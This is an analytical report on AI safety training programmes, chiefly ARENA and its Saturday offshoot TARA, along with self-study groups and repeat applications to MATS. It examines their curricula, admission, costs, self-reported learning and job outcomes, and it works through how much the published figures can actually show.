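Participants next do this for many rays and walls together. PyTorch can stack the equations for every ray-wall pair into one array and solve them with a single instruction, which is far faster than the loop a beginner would write to handle one pair at a time. But if a ray runs parallel to a wall, the equations for that pair have no unique solution, and the solver may stop with an error and return no results for the whole batch. Participants have to find such pairs first, replace their equations with solvable ones, and mark them as misses afterwards.

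Solid objects are made of triangles, and each ray now needs three equations per triangle. A picture of 100 by 100 points has 10,000 rays, so 400 triangles require 4 million sets of equations. At nine numbers per set and four bytes per number, the array takes 144 megabytes. A picture ten times as wide and high would take 14.4 gigabytes, which is more memory than many graphics processors have. The participant then has to divide the work into smaller batches, as engineers do when they train models.

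#### An error that gives no warning

Working with arrays also teaches people to check the arrays' shapes. Suppose a model predicts 1, 2 and 3, and the right answers are also 1, 2 and 3. The average squared error should be zero. But if the code stores the predictions as a column and the answers as a plain list, PyTorch subtracts every answer from every prediction. This gives nine differences instead of three, and the average of their squares is 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.33.

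The program keeps running, and training on this error pushes the model towards predicting the average answer every time. An engineer who has made this mistake in an exercise is more likely to suspect it when a safety experiment gives a disappointing result.

### Pair programming

Participants spend most of each day working through the exercises in pairs, using pair programming. One person types while the other reads along, looks for mistakes and thinks about the next step, and they swap regularly. In the parallel-ray problem, for instance, the person typing may be working on the equations while the other asks what happens when there is no solution. Explaining each step aloud also shows both of them what they have not understood.

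Working in pairs is less effective if one partner is much faster, because the other can end up watching. ARENA asks participants to fill in a two-minute form at the end of every day, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with people they work well with. Teaching assistants help pairs that get stuck.

ARENA reports that pair programming divided opinion more than anything else in the eighth round. Most participants still liked it, and many called it the most valuable format for this material. About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being too fast, and some proposed longer lectures and less time in pairs.

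Hiring managers told MATS that new researchers needed practice in coordinating with other people and navigating large codebases. Pair programming helps with coordination, but ARENA's exercises are mostly small and self-contained, so they probably help much less with navigating large codebases.

### Who gets a place

About 370 people applied for the 30 places in the seventh round. They filled in a form, took a coding test of short algorithm puzzles, and then had an interview. ARENA selected 34 people, nine of whom could not come, and added four who had impressed it in earlier rounds. Seven of the 29 participants were software engineers.

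| Round | Applications | Participants | More than a year as a software engineer | Estimated weeks to learn the material alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (September 2024) | about 350 | 33 | at least 10 | 10.2 |
| 5.0 (April 2025) | about 350 | 28 | 5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (September 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 6 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 (January 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 (May 2026) | 571 | 26 | 4 | 9.6 |

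In the fourth round, ten participants had more than four years' experience as software engineers. By the eighth, only one participant was working as a software engineer when the course began, while 12 had a doctorate or were studying for one and eight came from safety work or fellowships. ARENA accepted 5–6% of applicants for the eighth round (it gives both 30 and 35 as the number selected), about the same share as received offers from MATS for summer 2026.

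ARENA calls itself "not a true entry-level AI safety programme" and expects participants to have strong programming skills and some knowledge of both machine learning and safety. It is therefore not an easy first step for people whom fellowships reject.

#### Selecting for safety

ARENA graduates can train models, run them efficiently and build agents, skills that any AI company would pay for. ARENA therefore selects applicants first on how likely they are to work on safety instead of general AI development, and second on technical ability, especially in programming. It advertises in fairly narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and online groups for people in AI safety, so that most applicants already know something about the subject.

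ARENA keeps some details of its selection process private so that applicants cannot prepare for them. This makes sense, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the process works.

The emphasis on safety may keep some engineers out of ARENA. The fifth round had fewer software engineers than the fourth and more people who had doctorates or were studying for them. ARENA had not intended this, but thought the cause might be the high value it placed on substantial engagement with safety. A student has more time for reading groups and small research projects than someone with a full-time programming job, and an engineer who has never looked at a safety job board may not hear about the course.

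In a survey on the last day of the eighth round, all but one of the 26 participants said they had a safety job, were applying for one or planned to. The other was heading for work in the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. This is good evidence of what they intended, but it can't show whether any of them later changed their minds for a better-paid offer.

Some participants find out that the field is not for them. After the fourth round, two of the 33 were less sure that it suited them. ARENA counted this as a benefit, because the course had been a fairly cheap way to find out. A reader replied that five weeks with travel and housing paid did not seem particularly cheap compared with a hackathon.

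### How much participants think they learn

Participants rate their own skills out of ten before the course and again on the last day. These are the averages for the two most recent rounds:

| Skill | 7.0 before | 7.0 after | 8.0 before | 8.0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
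| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

The gains are large and similar in both rounds. People probably did improve, as the ratings indicate, since we would expect them to learn something from five weeks of full-time practice with good teachers. The ratings are a much less reliable measure of how much they improved.

One problem is that participants' idea of the scale changes as they learn. A participant might rate herself 4 for reinforcement learning before the course and 7 after it, a gain of three points. But now that she knows how much she had to learn, she might give her earlier self a 2, which would make the gain five points. Another participant might learn just as much but become so aware of what is left to learn that his rating hardly changes.

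Some participants in the sixth round told ARENA that their first ratings had been a poor baseline for this reason. On the last day of the seventh round, ARENA asked people how accurate their first ratings had been, and roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. The errors may therefore partly cancel out in the average. Asking people to rate their earlier selves again would be better, because it would show the size of each error.

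Neither question tests whether the final ratings are accurate. In the seventh round, participants' confidence in identifying circuits (groups of a model's components that together perform a task) rose from 4.2 to 8.7, although they rated themselves only 7.0 in interpretability overall. They had just practised finding circuits with a teaching assistant nearby. ARENA concludes that the week turned beginners into "competent practitioners", but someone who can repeat an exercise may still struggle with a model that nobody has studied.

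A better test would give participants model-training code with bugs in it on the first day, and another program of equal difficulty on the last, and count how many bugs they find each time. After the second round, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures that did not depend on self-reports, and planned to judge capstone projects on understanding, originality, teamwork, clear explanation and code quality. ARENA's reports on the later rounds still rely mainly on surveys taken before and after the course.

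#### Nine weeks alone or four weeks together

Participants in the seventh round estimated that they would have needed 9.4 weeks to learn alone what the course taught in four. The estimate covers neural networks (1.6 weeks), interpretability (3.2), reinforcement learning (3.0) and evaluations (1.6), but not the capstone.

The estimate has been between nine and 11 weeks in all five rounds since September 2024. (The weekly figures for the fourth round add up to 10.8, not the 10.2 that ARENA gives as the total.) Different groups make similar guesses, but people who have just finished a course can't easily judge how long they would have taken without it. They may forget how often a teaching assistant saved them an afternoon of work, or underestimate how well they would have managed without one.

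The question also assumes that participants would have finished the material on their own. In the fourth round, ARENA asked them to imagine having its exercises but no lectures, teaching assistants or partner. Many people who start a free online course under those conditions give up, and for them ARENA should be compared with only the part they would have completed.

### Few job results

The reports contain little evidence that the course gets people jobs. At the end of the fifth round, eight of the 28 participants had offers of full-time safety work or were continuing in it, but ARENA acknowledges that most of them already had these offers when the course began. They took the course largely because the material would help them do the work better.

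Six participants in the eighth round had confirmed safety jobs, but all six had received their offers before the course. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a result of attending ARENA. In the seventh round, four participants were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course. Across both rounds, ARENA can therefore link the applications of three of 55 participants to the course. Its description of the eighth round's results as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool" seems overstated.

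The last day of the course is too early to judge its results, because employers often take months to hire and many participants go on to a fellowship first. When ARENA (2025) invited applications for the seventh round, it mentioned alumni at MATS, LASR Labs, Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AISI, but not how many people from each round got there. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the participants in the second round after about six months. Doing this for every round would make the results much more informative.

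Even with complete job records, measuring what difference the course made would require comparing participants with applicants who only just missed a place. The same is true for Anthropic's fellows.

With rounds this small, the comparison would take years. Suppose ARENA followed ten applicants on each side of the admission line in each of five rounds, and 50% of those admitted had a safety job a year later, compared with 30% of those rejected. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 19 points. The result would barely count as evidence that the course had helped, and a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

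### What a place costs

ARENA's main published funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy first supported the course in February 2023 and later gave it £100,000. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a further £245,895 in July 2024, about two months before the fourth round. If that round used all of the money, each of its 33 places cost:

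£245,895 ÷ 33 = about £7,450

One reader of ARENA's report on the fourth round made the same assumption, but Open Philanthropy describes the grant as general support for the programme rather than tying it to a particular round. Some of it may have paid for new exercises or later work, and other donors may have contributed to the fourth round.

The next grant was much larger, at £817,200 according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). ARENA refers to the seventh round as part of its "2025 grant period". If that period also included the fifth and sixth rounds, the grant paid for 84 participants, at about £9,700 each. If it included the eighth round as well, the cost was about £7,400 each. So a place probably costs the funder between £7,000 and £10,000, part of which pays for exercises that anyone can use for free.

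This leaves out participants' lost earnings. An engineer who earns £80,000 a year and takes five weeks of unpaid leave loses about £7,700 before tax, which roughly doubles the total cost. Some people struggle to get the time off at all. ARENA gave participants in the fourth round only about a month's notice, and thought it had lost some good people as a result. It now gives six weeks' notice.

Participants in the seventh round estimated that it saved each of them 5.4 weeks of study. At £9,700 a place, that is about £1,800 for every week saved. If speed were the only benefit, a funder might do just as well to spend the same money paying somebody more than £1,000 a week to work through the free exercises at home for all 9.4 weeks.

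Someone studying at home would miss the connections, which participants value almost as highly as the skills, and might never finish. One participant in the eighth round thought they could have learned the material alone in not much more time, but said that ARENA had supplied "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone.

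## TARA, a Saturday course for people who keep their jobs

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches part of ARENA's material in participants' home cities on 14 Saturdays, so that they can keep working or studying during the week. ARENA pays for travel and housing but requires five weeks in London, which may be impossible for an engineer in Sydney with a job and small children.

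Yanni Kyriacos, who then led AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, proposed the course in late 2024. He thought ARENA was out of reach for most technical people in the two countries because it was very selective and required going overseas and taking a long time off work. He considered a residential bootcamp, but flights and housing would have multiplied the budget by five to ten. Earlier that year his group had surveyed 21 people it considered especially promising, and he expected a Saturday course to help with five of their ten biggest obstacles.

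Ryan Kidd of MATS paid for the whole first round. At Australian conferences he had met students and professional software engineers who wanted to learn safety research engineering but couldn't leave work for a month in Britain. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's group.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* similarly argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers but not those in the middle. Its evidence is mostly stories from people who have struggled to get in. The falling number of experienced software engineers at ARENA is at least consistent with this argument.

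### A week of the course

The first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Gardner-Challis and Castaing, two of the organisers, describe it in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (2025). Each group met on Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 for an hour's lecture, followed by pair programming with a different partner every week.

The only teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, worked remotely. A pair that got stuck had to explain the problem to him on a screen while he was also helping people in another city. *Apply to be a TA for TARA* listed the pay as A$70 an hour for about ten hours a week, which covered the Saturday session and weekday questions online.

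The organisers changed the pairs so that participants would meet more people, and expected the mix of experience to help them learn. But some participants felt held back by the gap in skill, and partners were not always fully engaged. TARA had only about ten people in each city and one session a week, so it couldn't match partners as carefully as ARENA does.

Kyriacos had planned for 10 to 15 hours of work a week. Outside the project phase, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes across the weekdays, or just under 11 hours a week including the Saturday. *Getting into AI Safety*, a notice for a talk by Kyriacos, now gives the expected weekday study time as two to seven hours.

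### Fitting ARENA into 14 Saturdays

TARA covers roughly one day of ARENA's material each Saturday. The full five weeks would therefore take 25 Saturdays, and the organisers had to choose what to keep:

| Weeks | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Optimisation, neural networks and other foundations |
| 4–8 | Transformers and interpretability |
| 9–11 | Evaluations |
| 12–14 | Project |

TARA had eleven Saturdays of exercises, compared with about 20 days at ARENA before the capstone week, so it taught a little over half the material. It dropped reinforcement learning entirely, and several participants said they missed it. Without it, an engineer would be poorly prepared for a job like the one Anthropic advertised, building tools to detect reward hacks. TARA's invitation for the first round of 2026 lists reinforcement learning again, although the course is still 14 weeks long. Gardner-Challis and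 Castaing had suggested making room for it by improving the structure and cutting the least useful exercises.

Participants found week 8 the hardest. It covers OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Researchers study the model to find out how it keeps track of the board.

For the three-week project, some participants added tests to the inspect-evals library or worked on making Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, run better. Both meant working with code that other people had written and would go on using, which may have given them practice that ARENA's exercises mostly lack. Others did small research projects, and one was turning theirs into a paper on removing knowledge about biological weapons from language models.

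AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* will handle the shortage of time differently, by having each person work through the parts of ARENA that matter most for their own goals. From November 2026 it will offer 14 Saturdays with an instructor, for up to 12 people at a time. Somebody who needs reinforcement learning can choose it, but may find it harder to get a partner working on the same exercise.

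### Admission, the bond and who finished

TARA had 46 applicants for its first round and admitted 21, or 46%, whereas ARENA admits 5–6%. The organisers chose mainly from written applications, without interviews, and later said they would consider adding interviews and coding tests. About 45% of the participants were full-time professionals. The others included students, who also can't easily take five weeks away during term.

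TARA accepts almost half its applicants, which makes it harder to require an interest in safety. When Kidd funded TARA, he warned that people might use the training to work on AI capabilities, and he advised selecting for values as well as skill. A commenter on a similar course in Singapore said that many people would love a free machine-learning bootcamp whether or not they cared about safety.

Each TARA participant paid a bond of A$150. Those who came to at least ten of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got A$165 back. Nineteen of the 21 (90%) did so. ARENA kept 26 of the 27 people who started its eighth round, but they had cleared five weeks for it. Losing only two people over three months of Saturdays is a good result, even though people could miss four sessions and still finish. The bond may have helped, but A$150 is not much to a working engineer. Not wanting to let down a partner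 may have been a stronger reason to turn up.

#### Would they have finished alone?

TARA asked its finishers how likely they were to complete ARENA's curriculum independently, whereas ARENA asked about time saved. Their average answer was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 put their chances at 30% or lower.

If those estimates are right, about eight of the 19 would have finished anyway:

19 × 0.418 = 7.9

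The course then made the difference for about 11 people. It cost A$18,880 in total, or roughly A$1,700 for each of those 11.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. People tend to be optimistic about finishing what they start, so the true chance of finishing alone may have been much lower than 41.8%. But people who have just enjoyed a course may overestimate how much it helped them. Participants were also estimating their chance of finishing the whole ARENA curriculum, while TARA had asked them to do only about half of it.

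### What A$899 a place leaves out

Dividing the A$18,880 by 21 participants gives A$899 each, or about £430 at 2025 exchange rates. One more participant would have added only A$382, because the biggest costs were fixed. At the advertised rate, the teaching assistant alone cost just over half the total:

14 weeks × 10 hours × A$70 = A$9,800

But the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and they acknowledged that the cost would otherwise be much higher. Paying two organisers A$50 an hour for ten hours a week each over 20 weeks, for example, would have added A$20,000 and raised the cost to about A$1,850 a place. TARA also got free rooms from the company Bellroy in Melbourne and the Sydney Knowledge Hub, and used exercises that ARENA's funders had paid for.

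Even A$1,850 is less than £900, while a place at ARENA costs £7,000 to £10,000. One organiser estimated that TARA's model was five to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, although the first round looked more than 20 times cheaper. That estimate seems reasonable, but the comparison makes TARA look like better value than it is, because its participants covered much less material.

Much of the saving comes from teaching people where they already live, which a full-time course could also do. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)*, a funding proposal that borrowed from TARA's, outlined plans for a four-week, full-time course for 12 people in June 2025. The organisers asked for about US$15,300, or US$1,275 a person, and, like TARA's, did not pay themselves from the grant. They timed the course for the university holidays and aimed it at people more junior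 than ARENA's participants.

The main benefit of teaching on Saturdays is that participants don't lose five weeks' wages by taking unpaid leave. But they give up 14 Saturdays and some evenings, which may be hard for a parent without weekend childcare.

### Two larger rounds in 2026

The first round of 2026 ran from March to June in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila and Tokyo. According to *TARA Round 1, 2026* (2026), a last call for applicants, TARA had accepted about 75 people and still had nine places left in some cities after the January deadline. TARA had planned for each remote teaching assistant to support about 26 participants in two cities.

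TARA considered 12 cities for its second round, which runs from September to December. Taipei, Hong Kong, Auckland, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad were new. The final choice depended on the number and strength of applicants. TARA advertised for teachers at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or A$14,560 each over 14 weeks. If each teacher has 26 participants, that is A$560 per participant, compared with A$467 in 2025.

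TARA's call for applicants to the second round gives its "results so far" as a 90% likelihood of recommending the course, with 95% very or extremely satisfied with its management and 91% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. These figures probably combine the 2025 round with the first round of 2026, and they don't show how many of the 75 finished.

Some of TARA's advertising has also been more flattering than its own report. In 2025 participants gave an average of 9.43 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the course. A later advert presented this as 94% of participants recommending it, which is a different claim. In the report, 15 of 19 finishers (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety and one was less motivated, but the advert put the share who were more motivated at 89%.

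### Nine of 15 graduates

TARA's most important claim is that nine of the 15 graduates it surveyed from 2025 (60%) found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. Four of the 19 people who finished the course are missing from that figure, and people who have found a job they are proud of are probably more likely to answer. The rate for all 19 would be 47% if none of the four found anything and 68% if all of them did.

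The sample is also so small that, even if the 15 people had been chosen at random, the true rate for people like them could be between about 36% and 80%.

Kyriacos had set targets before the course began, which makes the results easier to judge:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 participants | 21 |
| At least 80% complete the course | 90% |
| Over 25% of projects good enough to publish | Two research outputs published after six months |
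| Over 50% in AI safety roles within 12 months | 60% of those tracked in a role or a fellowship |

The last result doesn't show whether TARA met its target, because a fellowship is further training rather than a job. TARA reported that after six months, 29% had won places on competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles. These can't be shares of all 19 finishers, since five people would be 26% and six would be 32%. If the proportion in roles did not rise much in the following six months, TARA missed the target.

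The word "role" also covers a range of jobs. Soon after the course, three participants had part-time safety work that they had found through their projects. Zac Broeren, a master's student in AI, studied a chess-playing model for his project. He was accepted into SPAR, a part-time research programme, in 2025 and now manages TARA's technical programme. These are steps into the field, but they are different from an engineer leaving a bank for a full-time research post.

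Some of the nine might have found a fellowship or job without TARA, especially as the first round included people already doing machine-learning research at universities. TARA could partly check this by asking the 25 applicants it rejected whether they found safety work. Those applicants were probably weaker on average, so the comparison would make TARA look better than it is. But if many of them had also found such work, the 60% would be much less impressive.

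### The claims about quality and scale

Gardner-Challis and Castaing write that TARA keeps over 70% of the quality of existing full-time courses, but they don't explain how they measured quality. TARA asked participants each week whether they could explain the material to a newcomer, and most were moderately to very confident. These answers can't be compared with the skill ratings that ARENA collects. Giving both groups the same debugging test would be a first step toward comparing the two courses.

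The figure could be about right for the exercises TARA teaches, but it seems too high for the whole course, because TARA covers about half the material and offers fewer of the connections that ARENA's participants value. TARA's participants did not share an office with safety organisations, and the organisers admitted giving too little support after the course ended.

They also think TARA could train more than 1,000 people a year. Two rounds with 84 places each, like the first of 2026, would train at most 168 people a year, so TARA would have to grow sixfold. Each round of 500 people would need 19 teachers, at the planned 26 people per teacher, and about 38 city groups. Each teacher must know most of ARENA's curriculum and be free every Saturday for three months. Only 143 people took part in ARENA's last five rounds, and many of them now have other work. TARA's own graduates could provide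 some of the teachers.

Funding 1,000 places may be easier than finding enough good applicants. At A$1,850 each, the places would cost A$1.85 million, or roughly £890,000, which is close to ARENA's largest grant. But TARA had to extend its deadline to fill 84 places.

The organisers see TARA as preparation for programmes such as MATS and LASR Labs. MATS made only 126 offers for summer 2026, so another 1,000 well-prepared applicants would mostly make it harder to get in. The extra applicants might raise the standard of the fellows, but they would not increase the number of mentors.

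Distance would also be a problem again for many graduates, since the best-known fellowships are mainly in Berkeley and London. Kidd noted that Australians can get American and British work visas fairly easily, and Kyriacos hoped that Australia would open its own AI safety institute and hire local engineers. Participants in Manila or Delhi generally find it harder to get visas. An engineer who took TARA because they couldn't leave their family for five weeks may be even less able to move abroad for a job.

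## Study groups and second applications

The best-known programmes reject most of their applicants, and some people who would get in can't travel or take the time off. Both groups can use ARENA's whole curriculum for free. On its page for independent learners, ARENA explains that it had far more applications than places, and that the field needs training that can reach many more people. The exercises come with solutions, and learners can run them in a browser through Google Colab, which provides a graphics processor.

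Many people have at least looked at ARENA's exercises. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) counted 777 personal copies on GitHub, the site that hosts the exercises, in August 2026. Making a copy takes one click, though, and nobody knows how many of these people finished. ARENA now keeps all the material on a single learning site and plans to add user accounts and progress trackers, which might eventually show how many people finish.

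### Studying alone

In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 graduate of the London course advises independent learners not to do everything. London participants follow one timetable so that they are easier to pair up, but someone working alone can skip whatever doesn't interest them. The graduate would leave out ray tracing, for instance, but do nearly all of the day on building a transformer.

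Learners with no partner or teaching assistant to ask may be tempted to read the solutions. For an important exercise, the graduate suggests identifying exactly what information is missing, taking only that from the solution, and returning to the problem. For routine tasks, such as sending results to a logging tool, it's fine to copy the answer. The exercises are rated for importance and difficulty, and the graduate suggests mostly ignoring the difficulty rating, because some of the hardest exercises are also the most important.

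The graduate also proposes a low-effort way to test whether studying alone will work. The learner does enough of the prerequisites to move on, then the day on image-recognition networks, then the day on transformers, and notes how long each takes. A learner who gets through all three can probably manage the rest, while one who is still stuck on image-recognition networks after two weeks has learned fairly early that they need a group or a course.

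#### Nine weeks of study at ten hours a week

Participants in ARENA's seventh round guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken them 9.4 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is 376 hours. An engineer with ten hours a week to spare would need about 38 weeks, for example from the beginning of October to around the end of June.

| Subject | Full-time weeks alone | Hours | Weeks at 10 hours |
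|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1.6 | 64 | 6.4 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.2 | 128 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 120 | 12.0 |
| Evaluations | 1.6 | 64 | 6.4 |
| **Total** | **9.4** | **376** | **37.6** |

Real learners differ enormously from this average. In *ARENA learning experience*, one of them logged 42.7 hours in total, with only 8.7 on the fundamentals, after skipping some exercises and probably using an older, shorter version. Deco, in *Deco's Quick takes*, describes a much slower pace. Deco, an app developer who had lost his job, spent four weeks on the fundamentals and was still working on them at the end. He wrote flashcards, watched videos and did the extra reading, because gaps in linear algebra and PyTorch had held him back on an earlier course. (Claude edited the account, as Deco says, so some of the tidier lessons in it may be Claude's.)

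A commenter on the graduate's advice objected that 38 weeks is a long time to go without producing anything an employer can see. Even at one day of exercises a week, the 20 days of teaching would take almost half a year, and the commenter thought that projects, rather than more exercises, led to opportunities in AI safety.

An engineer who wants to build evaluations could cut the plan roughly in half. In its guide to the exercises, ARENA treats only the first two sets on transformers and interpretability as essential. The London course gives that subject five days, so two of them should take about two-fifths of the 128 hours. With the neural network and evaluation exercises, the total is:

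64 + 51 + 64 = 179 hours, or about 18 weeks

This leaves 20 of the 38 weeks for a project. The engineer would know little about reinforcement learning, but could learn it later if a job required it.

### Groups without a teacher

People were looking for study partners in AI safety well before ARENA. In August 2022, Eric K asked in *Technical AI Alignment Study Group* whether anyone wanted to work through a reading list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which concentrated on mathematical theory. He wanted a partner mainly so that both would keep going. Nobody replied under the post.

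ARENA's Slack workspace now makes it easier to find study partners. People propose online or in-person groups in one channel, and each group then starts its own. Others recruit on forums. One organiser planned to study the ARENA curriculum with a group that would meet online, with a New York section if enough people were interested. The organiser asked prospective members about their experience, the hours they could spare and their preferred group size. The group offered accountability and someone to ask for help, and members did not need to have applied anywhere first.

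Some groups form inside existing communities. At the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York, several members studied the exercises together, and one of them later listed the chapters, from ray tracing to evaluations, on the page titled *ARENA*. The member never wrote up notes, so it's unclear how far the group got. According to BAISC's *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group*, students at Bristol base their sessions on ARENA and a BlueDot course.

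*ARENA in 12 weeks* is an anonymous plan for part-time study groups. Members read a short explanation during the week, then meet for three to four hours in fixed groups of two or three to work through one set of exercises. They need to know Python and school mathematics, but not machine learning. Each week's material separates core sections from optional ones. Groups that get stuck may read the solution and then try to derive it themselves.

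Twelve meetings total 36 to 48 hours, so the plan can cover only part of the course. It spends four weeks on neural networks and eight on transformers and interpretability, and omits reinforcement learning and evaluations. Omitting evaluations is an odd choice for a software engineer, since they are the part of ARENA closest to ordinary software work. A group could replace three or four of the later interpretability weeks with evaluations.

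#### What members can do for each other

Regular meetings give study group members a reason to keep up with the reading. *August 2025 review* (2025), written by someone then applying to MATS, describes AI Safety Collab, an eight-week European discussion programme, as a "lightweight accountability group". Members can also find each other's mistakes. ARENA's exercises include automatic tests, which catch functions that return wrong answers, but a partner may notice that a function gives the right answer only by luck or that nobody else could maintain it.

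Groups of three cope with absences better than pairs. If each member independently makes it to 80% of meetings, both members of a pair will turn up 64% of the time, while at least two members of a group of three will turn up about 90% of the time. In groups of four or more, somebody will usually be watching instead of typing, unless the group splits into pairs.

Who the partners are probably matters more than how many there are. Before studying alone, Deco took ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, where he was often the weaker partner. He found it twice as useful to have someone show him a concept as to struggle with it by himself. Three beginners can't teach one another this way, and they may all share the same misunderstanding. A group would avoid much of this problem if it persuaded one experienced engineer to join, even for an hour a fortnight.

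None of these groups has published a completion rate. TARA's 90% doesn't indicate what theirs would be, because TARA had paid teaching, a deposit and organisers who noticed when people were missing. TARA's finishers put their own chances of completing ARENA independently at 41.8% on average, even though they had just completed a 14-week programme.

In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an ARENA staff member wrote that people generally struggle to work through the exercises on their own. He also mentioned an unpublished ARENA comparison of applicants close to the admission line. Those who attended apparently did better afterwards than those who didn't, although he acknowledged that having ARENA on their CVs might explain the difference. An ARBOx organiser thought that much of that course's benefit came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people would find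 hard to get from the exercises alone.

#### What a group can't supply

A study group can't pay its members or give them an office, and it can't help with immigration the way MATS does for fellows in Berkeley. It also can't give them much computing power, though most of the exercises need only one GPU.

The lack of a reference is probably more serious. Hiring managers told MATS that they trusted the word of a colleague who had worked with the candidate. Another beginner can vouch that someone came to every meeting and wrote good code, but an employer has no reason to trust a beginner's judgement of research. To get a reference for research ability, a member has to do something that an established researcher will see.

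### Work that an outsider can show

Finished exercises are weak evidence of skill, because they have right answers and the solutions are public. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who had been both a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, argues that real research consists largely of decisions the exercises leave out, such as how to design an experiment or set up the machines to run it. It proposes that participants learn the material beforehand and spend the course on one-week research projects. Several readers liked the projects but thought too few people would manage the preparation. Someone studying alone can switch to projects at any time.

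Small pull requests are a good way to start, and ARENA accepts them. ARENA generates the Colab notebooks, web pages and solution files for each set of exercises from one master Python file, so a learner who finds a bug should correct that file, and ARENA's staff then run code that updates the rest. Fixing a typo this way is very weak evidence of skill, but it teaches the routine that contributors follow on larger projects, such as Inspect and its library of ready-made tests. Adding a new evaluation to that library is much stronger evidence, because other people will run it and complain if it breaks.

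Replications test an engineer's judgement as well as their coding. Suppose a paper reports that a model refused 80% of 200 harmful requests, and an engineer repeats the study with 200 new requests of the same kind and gets 72%. The drop could be due to chance rather than a failure to replicate, because the margin of error on the difference is slightly more than eight points with samples of this size. A careful engineer would say so in the write-up, check whether the company had updated the model in the meantime, and read some transcripts to see whether the scorer had missed any polite refusals. The write-up shows an employer how the engineer thinks, which a merged bug fix rarely does.

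SPAR, the part-time research programme, similarly recommends that technical applicants complete the ARENA curriculum and do independent research, and it calls paper replications "a solid start". Unlike members of a study group, SPAR participants work under a mentor who may later recommend them. They work 10 to 30 hours a week for three months, according to Deco, so some can keep their jobs.

Deco started applying to SPAR and realised that he didn't much want to read and write papers or apply for funding. He preferred building tools that researchers could use. It was useful to learn this before committing three months, and he might not have learned it from the exercises.

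BlueDot's free course, *Technical AI Safety*, is an easier first step. It takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, and participants meet online in groups of about eight with an expert. The work is reading, writing and discussion, so it won't teach anyone to train a model. People who finish the course can apply for a project programme in which an expert helps them produce a first piece of public work, and BlueDot makes small grants to some who want to build something.

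Hackathons are open to anyone. Replying to a request for help in *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, one commenter recommended those run by Apart Research, partly because a good project gives participants something to discuss at their next interview. Unsuccessful applications can also lead to research ideas. In *Honest take on AI safety programs*, an applicant rejected by several programmes says that the reading done for those applications led to an idea for a study of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal numerical values.

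Public work may also help when a language model grades CVs, as one did for MATS in 2026. An engineer whose commercial code is private could list a public evaluation instead.

### Second applications to MATS

About a quarter of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the working analysis described earlier, compares them with the rest:

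| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, all tracks | 567 | 1,633 |
| Won a place in a stream's ranking, all tracks | 86 (15.2%) | 102 (6.2%) |
| Reached stage 3, empirical track | 278 | 513 |
| Won a place in a ranking, of those at stage 3 | 72 (25.9%) | 75 (14.6%) |

Returning applicants were about 2.4 times as likely to be in a ranking. According to the analysis, they were also more likely to receive an offer, but it gives no figures for this.

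The writer attributes most of the gap to the early stages, and thinks the streams saw little difference between the two groups. The table doesn't really support this. Among people who had reached stage 3, returning applicants were still 1.8 times as likely to win a place, and the gap was wider (11 percentage points) than among all applicants (9 points). The early stages also matter. The number of returning applicants at stage 3 was 49% of all returning applicants, compared with 31% for first-timers, though these percentages are rough because they compare one track with all tracks.

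MATS's formula can't explain why the streams preferred returning applicants. At stage 3, their average score was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.44 for first-timers. Perhaps returning applicants did better on work tests, chose their streams more sensibly or had better references.

#### Learning or persistence

Some rejected applicants surely learned something and came back stronger, but these figures can't confirm it, because they could be the same if nobody had learned anything.

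In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 first-time applicants, 100 are strong and have a 40% chance of being ranked by a stream, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. The streams would rank 40 of the strong applicants and 18 of the others, or 5.8% overall. That would leave 60 strong applicants and 882 others unranked.

Next year, 30 of the strong people try again, perhaps because they came close or because a mentor encouraged them. Only 60 of the others do. If everyone's chances are exactly what they were before, the streams will rank 12 of the strong applicants and about one of the others:

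13 ÷ 90 = 14%

So returning applicants do more than twice as well as first-timers, although none of them has improved. The only change is in who applied.

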